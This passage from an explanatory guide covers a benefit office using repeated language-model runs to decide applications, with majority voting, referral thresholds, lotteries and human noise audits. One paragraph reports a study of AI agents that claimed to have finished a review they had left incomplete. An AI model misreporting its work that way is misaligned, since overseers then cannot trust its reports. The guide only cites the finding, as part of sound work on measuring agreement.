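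9. Send the applicant the new decision, the reasons and the results of the checks. If the checks revealed a fault that could have affected other people, find their cases and review those too.

Steps 5 to 7 may take weeks if the supplier has to help. An applicant who needs the money for rent shouldn't have to wait for them, so the officer can make the new decision first and the technical investigation can continue afterwards.

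## Decide what to do when repeated runs disagree

In the appeal procedure above, the office learns how much the model's runs disagree only after it has refused someone. It could learn this sooner by running the model several times on each application before deciding. It would then need a rule for applications where the runs disagree. It can follow the majority, pass the case to a person, or hold a deliberate lottery, which some philosophers argue is right for certain goods.

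### Majority voting

Suppose an application has a 0.7 chance of GRANT in each run, and the runs are independent. The office runs it five times and follows the majority. The chance of three or more GRANTs is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

where 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to arrange three or four GRANTs among five runs. With fifteen runs, the chance of a majority for GRANT rises to 0.95. The last three columns of the table apply the earlier formula for pairwise disagreement, 2p(1 − p), to single runs and to whole panels of runs.

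| Chance of GRANT in one run | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 | Two single runs disagree | Two panels of 5 disagree | Two panels of 15 disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | over 0.999 | 0.18 | 0.02 | under 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.095 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Majority voting doesn't help when an application has a 0.5 probability of GRANT on each run, because the majority is as random as a single run. At 0.51, it would take about 6,800 runs for the majority to be GRANT 95 percent of the time. Voting also requires the runs to vary independently, and greedy runs on an idle server may not.

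Voting makes the model's most frequent answer more likely to be the final one, even when that answer is wrong. If the applicant at 0.7 isn't entitled to the benefit, a vote over fifteen runs raises her chance of a wrongful grant from 70 to 95 percent. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting makes a correct answer less likely on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models answered every question at least 64 times. Compared with a single answer, a vote over 64 answers lowered the chance of being right on 57 percent of the questions for one model and 66 percent for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34 to 37 percent for the first model and from 27 to 31 percent for the second, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions.

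Those proportions are not very surprising. If voting gives the right answer only 37 percent of the time, the model's most common answer must be wrong on most questions, and a question counts as harmed even if voting only cuts its chance of a right answer from 5 percent to zero. A benefit office's model should do much better than that, but voting will still hurt the applicants whose files the model usually misreads.

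### Does agreement predict accuracy?

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1, with 50 answers per question in each test. On GPQA Diamond, the largest model reached at least 80 percent agreement in 77 percent of tests, and its majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those. The middle-sized model, when told to reason step by step, reached that level in 59 percent of tests, and its majority answer was wrong in 28 percent of those. Agreement correlated positively with correctness in all twelve comparisons, but the correlation never exceeded 0.6.

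GPT-4.1 is an old model, but a smaller check on Claude Opus 4.7 gave a similar result. On 88 percent of 48 questions, at least 80 percent of its answers agreed, and 36 percent of those majority answers were wrong. Some of the errors may be due to the questions, since Ding found that a minority of them seemed ambiguous or had a doubtful official answer.

Agreement was a better guide to correctness in a legal test. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) collected twelve answers from each of four models on 93 items about legal documents. When all twelve answers matched, they were correct 80 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the model. Jev, a decision model, had the most unanimous items but the lowest share of them correct. An office can't assume these figures apply to its own files, so it has to check agreement against known answers on those files.

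Repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer simply because the model is more likely to give that answer than any other. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each model was to give each answer to a question, then simulated independent votes from those probabilities. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement among wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81 to 93 percent on GPQA Diamond and 59 to 78 percent on competition mathematics. More runs give a more precise estimate of these probabilities but can't correct them.

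Larger models don't necessarily make fewer errors that repeat from run to run. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compared models of different sizes from two families. Inconsistent errors fell markedly as the models grew, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Checking answers against a second company's model catches only some of these errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both failed 15 of Ding's questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, more than twice the rate Ding expected by chance.

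An office that refers only disputed cases to a person can miss errors that both runs make. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports two runs in which GPT-5.4 sorted the same 1,131 research records. The runs disagreed on 94 records. Of the 316 records that were actually relevant, 29 were among those 94, and another 40 were among the 583 that both runs rejected. About one in three disputed records was therefore relevant, compared with about one in fifteen joint rejections. Checking the disputed records would be a good use of a person's time, but it would still miss the 40 relevant records that both runs rejected.

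### Set a threshold for referral

A consistency threshold is the level of agreement among runs below which a case goes to a person. The office sets this threshold by choosing how many runs to do and how many must agree, then weighing the errors that get through against its officers' time.

Take the rule that an application goes to an officer unless at least nine of ten runs agree. If the usual answer has a 0.95 chance in each run, the chance of an automatic decision is

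0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.95⁹ × 0.05 = 0.91

so about 9 percent of such applications go to an officer. At 0.8, 62 percent do. At 0.5, 98 percent do, and the other 2 percent get an automatic decision that is pure chance.

Suppose the office has 1,000 applications. The model always gives the same answer to 900 of them. Among the other 100, the probability that it gives its usual answer is 0.95 for 60 applications, 0.8 for 30 and 0.5 for 10.

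| Agreement required | Referred at 0.95 | Referred at 0.8 | Referred at 0.5 | Referrals per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1% | 32% | 89% | 19 |
| 9 of 10 | 9% | 62% | 98% | 34 |
| 10 of 10 | 40% | 89% | 99.8% | 61 |

If the office relied on single runs, about 14 of the 1,000 people would get the less common answer (3 from the first group of unsteady cases, 6 from the next and 5 from the last). Under the nine-of-ten rule, officers see 34 cases, and the less common answer is issued automatically only about once in 10,000 applications.

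In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 AI agents eight times each on whether they had been honest about leaving a review incomplete. All eight verdicts matched in 91 percent of cases, so a rule that required unanimity would have sent the other 69 to a person. In 43 of the 69, the disagreement was mainly about whether the agent had falsely said it was finished or had just failed to mention the gap. An office should look for patterns like this. If most of its disputed applications depend on how one phrase in the rules is interpreted, a clearer definition may settle more of them than extra runs would.

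The office can't treat nine out of ten as a 90 percent chance of being right. It has to run files with known answers and count the errors at each level of agreement. Suppose an officer's review costs €40 and corrects three-quarters of the model's errors, and the office puts the harm of a wrongful refusal at €2,000. A review is worth the money if

chance of error × 0.75 × €2,000 > €40

which means a chance of error above 2.7 percent. If a wrongful grant costs €1,000, the limit for grants is 5.3 percent. The office might find that unanimous refusals are wrong 2 percent of the time and nine-to-one refusals 6 percent. It should then refuse automatically only when all ten runs agree, and it may be able to accept less agreement for grants. Since no threshold catches an error that the model makes every time, officers should also review a random sample of unanimous decisions.

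That calculation assumes the officer never spoils a correct decision. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, gives a fuller formula for any system that replaces some of a model's answers:

gain per replaced answer = er − (1 − e)h

Here e is the share of those answers that were wrong, r is the share of wrong ones that the replacement corrects, and h is the share of right ones that it spoils. Suppose an officer corrects 75 percent of wrong decisions and spoils 10 percent of right ones. If 40 percent of the referred decisions were wrong, review adds 24 correct decisions per 100 referrals. If only 10 percent were wrong, review loses 1.5 correct decisions per 100. A method can also spot errors without fixing them. In one of Sethi's experiments, a checking method ranked a small model's right answers above its wrong ones almost perfectly, but every final outcome was the same as with a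 single run, and the method used more than four times as many calls.

An office can save some runs by stopping early. Under the nine-of-ten rule, it can stop once it has two of each answer, because neither can then reach nine. Ding simulated a different rule, which stopped when a consensus formed. That rule needed 60 percent fewer samples for the same error rate.

Reading the model's probabilities from a single run would take even less compute, but it doesn't work for every model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had Jev grade a set of chemistry answers five times. About 3 percent of its verdicts changed, all on cases where its average probability was within 0.1 of an even split. A model that reasons before answering may not show this uncertainty in its answer probabilities. In Bahuguna's tests of one model, even an answer that went against the model's own majority was typically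 at least 700 million times as probable as the next option when the model wrote it. The uncertainty was presumably in the reasoning, where only repeated runs would reveal it.

### Models that disagree after retraining

A conventional credit or fraud model may give the same answer every time it runs and still be arbitrary, because some people would get a different decision if the bank retrained it. Decisions changed in this way across the fraud models that Zhou and colleagues trained from 50 seeds.

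In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 simple models on different samples of the same data to predict which defendants would reoffend. All 100 made the same prediction for one person but split evenly on another, so the prediction for the second person would have depended on which model was used.

Their remedy resembles a consistency threshold. They train many models and calculate the chance that two of them agree about a person, which they call self-consistency. If it is below a chosen level, 0.75 in their examples, the system declines to decide. With 101 models, a level of 0.75 requires at least 87 to agree.

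With one type of model, nearly half the people in the reoffending data fell below that level. On a dataset about income, the system's predictions were wrong for close to 40 percent of the people it set aside, compared with 8 percent of those it made decisions for. A typical single model was wrong for about 17 percent of all the people. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning of error, even though most of the withheld predictions would have been right.

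Cooper and colleagues also tried a version in which each of the 101 voters was itself a majority vote among several models. It set fewer people aside, but on the income data, the error rate among the people it decided rose from 8 to 14 percent. A benefit office would run the same risk if it applied its threshold to panels. Two panels of fifteen runs usually agree about an application even when only seven in ten single runs give the same answer, so the office should measure agreement among single runs.

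The office should also compare referral rates between groups. Cooper and colleagues rarely found differences, though on the income data the simpler version set men aside more often than women. They argue that uneven referral can be better than deciding one group's cases less accurately. But a referral delays a payment, so the office needs to know which groups are waiting.

### Near-ties and like cases

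Referral costs money, so an office may prefer to use greedy decoding and accept one answer per file. The usual moral argument for this is that an office should treat like cases alike, so two applicants with identical files shouldn't get different answers because of a random number. This is hard to dispute for a benefit defined by law, because if the law has one correct answer for both files, two different answers mean that at least one applicant got a wrong answer.

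Greedy decoding meets this demand for identical files, but the decisions can still be arbitrary. Joshi and colleagues imagine a model completing a recipe, with a probability of 0.500 for "eggs" and 0.499 for "butter". Greedy decoding picks "eggs" every time unless small numerical differences change the order. If the words were REFUSE and GRANT, everyone with that file would be refused because of a difference of 0.001. Someone whose file made GRANT slightly more likely would always be granted. No official could give a good reason for the difference, even though both results would be repeatable.

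Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a single arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong anyone. Their examples are private employers and lenders. A lender whose model rejects good customers for a meaningless reason loses business, but it has no duty to applicants to pursue its own profits well. Creel and Hellman object to arbitrary decisions repeated at scale, because when many employers use the same screening system, one meaningless quirk can shut a person out of a whole field of work. They recommend making these decisions less uniform, partly by adding randomness.

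If ten employers use the same deterministic system and it rejects an applicant, she has no chance with any of them. If each employer instead used a system that gave her an independent 10 percent chance, her chance of being accepted by at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

The benefit case differs because the law sets out who qualifies. The office owes each applicant a correct answer, so it wrongs an entitled person by refusing her, even if it makes the mistake only once. Creel and Hellman allow for this by making an exception where other rights require a decision not to be arbitrary, citing criminal justice as an example.

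The worry about scale is even stronger for the office, because a refused applicant cannot apply elsewhere. But randomness is a poor remedy here. Suppose the model misreads one type of payslip and refuses 1,000 entitled people. If sampling granted 270 of the claims, the other 730 people would still not get money they are legally owed. The fault would also be harder to find, because each refusal could look like an isolated mistake. When all 1,000 get the same wrong answer, a single successful appeal can expose the error for everyone.

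### Lotteries for scarce goods

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that some decisions should be deliberately randomized. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a reason, based on fairness, for a particular person to receive a good. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney, and their chances of survival are 0.51 and 0.49. If the hospital automatically gives it to the first, the second patient's almost equal claim counts for nothing. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims would give the second patient a chance.

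The idea is less attractive if the chances are 0.99 and 0.01, because a win for the weaker claim would then seem very unfair. Jain and colleagues take this objection from another philosopher, Brad Hooker, and propose a compromise in which the strongest claims succeed outright and the lottery covers only people near the cut-off. They tested it on Swiss unemployment records, assuming that support programmes had places for a quarter of the people and aimed to reach those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Allocating half the places by lottery made the selection only 0.8 percent less accurate.

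Jain and colleagues' argument depends on scarcity. When the office grants an ordinary benefit to one applicant, it takes nothing from the next. The paper distinguishes claims from rights, which settle what must happen without comparing people. It also rejects lotteries in criminal justice, because each defendant needs a separate judgment. An applicant who meets the legal conditions for a benefit is in a similar position. If the office is unsure whether she meets them, it can ask her for another payslip, but more information about patients would not relieve a shortage of donor kidneys.

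Jain and colleagues include welfare benefits among their examples of scarce resources. A hardship fund might have money for 200 grants and 500 applicants who qualify. The office could reasonably draw lots, but a fair lottery needs weights that someone can defend and a draw that others can check. Sampling from a language model would be a bad way to run one. The applicant in the benefit case has a 73 percent chance of approval at a temperature of 1 and an 88 percent chance at 0.5, and neither figure measures how badly she needs the money.

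### Applying again

The chance of at least one success rises with each application, which helps a job-seeker with ten employers but is a problem for a public office. Suppose someone doesn't qualify for a benefit, but each run gives her a 10 percent chance of GRANT. If the office decides on single runs and she applies ten times, she has a 65 percent chance of getting the benefit.

People entitled to a benefit can go without it if they don't reapply after a refusal. If 1,000 entitled applicants have the same logits as the benefit case, the office refuses about 269 of them at temperature 1. If half of those apply once more, about 98 succeed and about 171 are left without the benefit, most of whom never reapplied. Applicants with more time or a good adviser are probably more likely to reapply, so the office would unintentionally favour them.

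Majority voting makes repeated applications almost useless for the person who doesn't qualify. With panels of fifteen, her chance of at least one approval in ten applications falls from 65 percent to about 0.03 percent. The nine-of-ten rule would almost never grant her claim automatically either, but it would send 26 percent of her applications to an officer. Over ten applications, she would have a 95 percent chance of reaching an officer at least once. If the officer doesn't know about the earlier applications, each referral is another chance for a mistaken approval.

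Greedy decoding should give the same answer for an identical file, but an applicant could reword hers and reapply. The office is better protected if it links her applications and checks what has changed. If nothing relevant has changed, the earlier decision stands and she can appeal against it. If her income has fallen, for example, she needs a new decision. Officials can also rerun a case until they get the answer they want, so an office that uses panels of runs has to decide in advance which runs will count.

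### Officers are inconsistent too

Referral helps only if officers handle close cases better than the model does, and people are often inconsistent. In a noise audit, an organisation has several of its staff judge the same cases separately and compares the results. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe one at an insurance company in *Noise* (2021). Executives expected two underwriters' prices for the same customer to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent.

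Court decisions can vary even more. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of US asylum rulings by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. The judges heard different applicants, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

*APRES* (2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on 25.9 percent of decisions in 2014 and 23 percent in 2021. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, a 23 percent disagreement rate would mean that each rejected nearly half of what the other accepted.

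These studies compare different people, but one person's judgments can vary too. Kahneman and his co-authors report that when software developers estimated the time for the same task on two different days, their figures differed by 71 percent on average.

*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders Assessment* (2026) comes closest to the benefit case. Doctors, psychologists and language models assessed how well people could function and decided whether they should receive disability support. The experts granted support slightly more often than the models, but neither group's decisions followed consistently from its own assessments.

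Findings like these are a fair reply to the demand that a model never vary. If two officers would disagree on 20% of the files and two runs of the model on 2%, using the model could make decisions more consistent. But the comparison doesn't excuse variation that the office could remove by changing one setting. It also doesn't measure accuracy, and a model's errors can affect far more people than one officer's. Human inconsistency is no substitute for a fair lottery either, because, as Jain and colleagues point out, social bias often concentrates the bad outcomes on people from marginalised groups.

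Before the office relies on referral, it should run its own noise audit by giving a sample of close files to two officers separately. If they often disagree, an applicant's result will depend on which officer opens her file instead of on which run the office used. The office may then need to ask applicants for more evidence or clarify the rule its officers disagree about. If a file is still close after that, two officers should decide it together.
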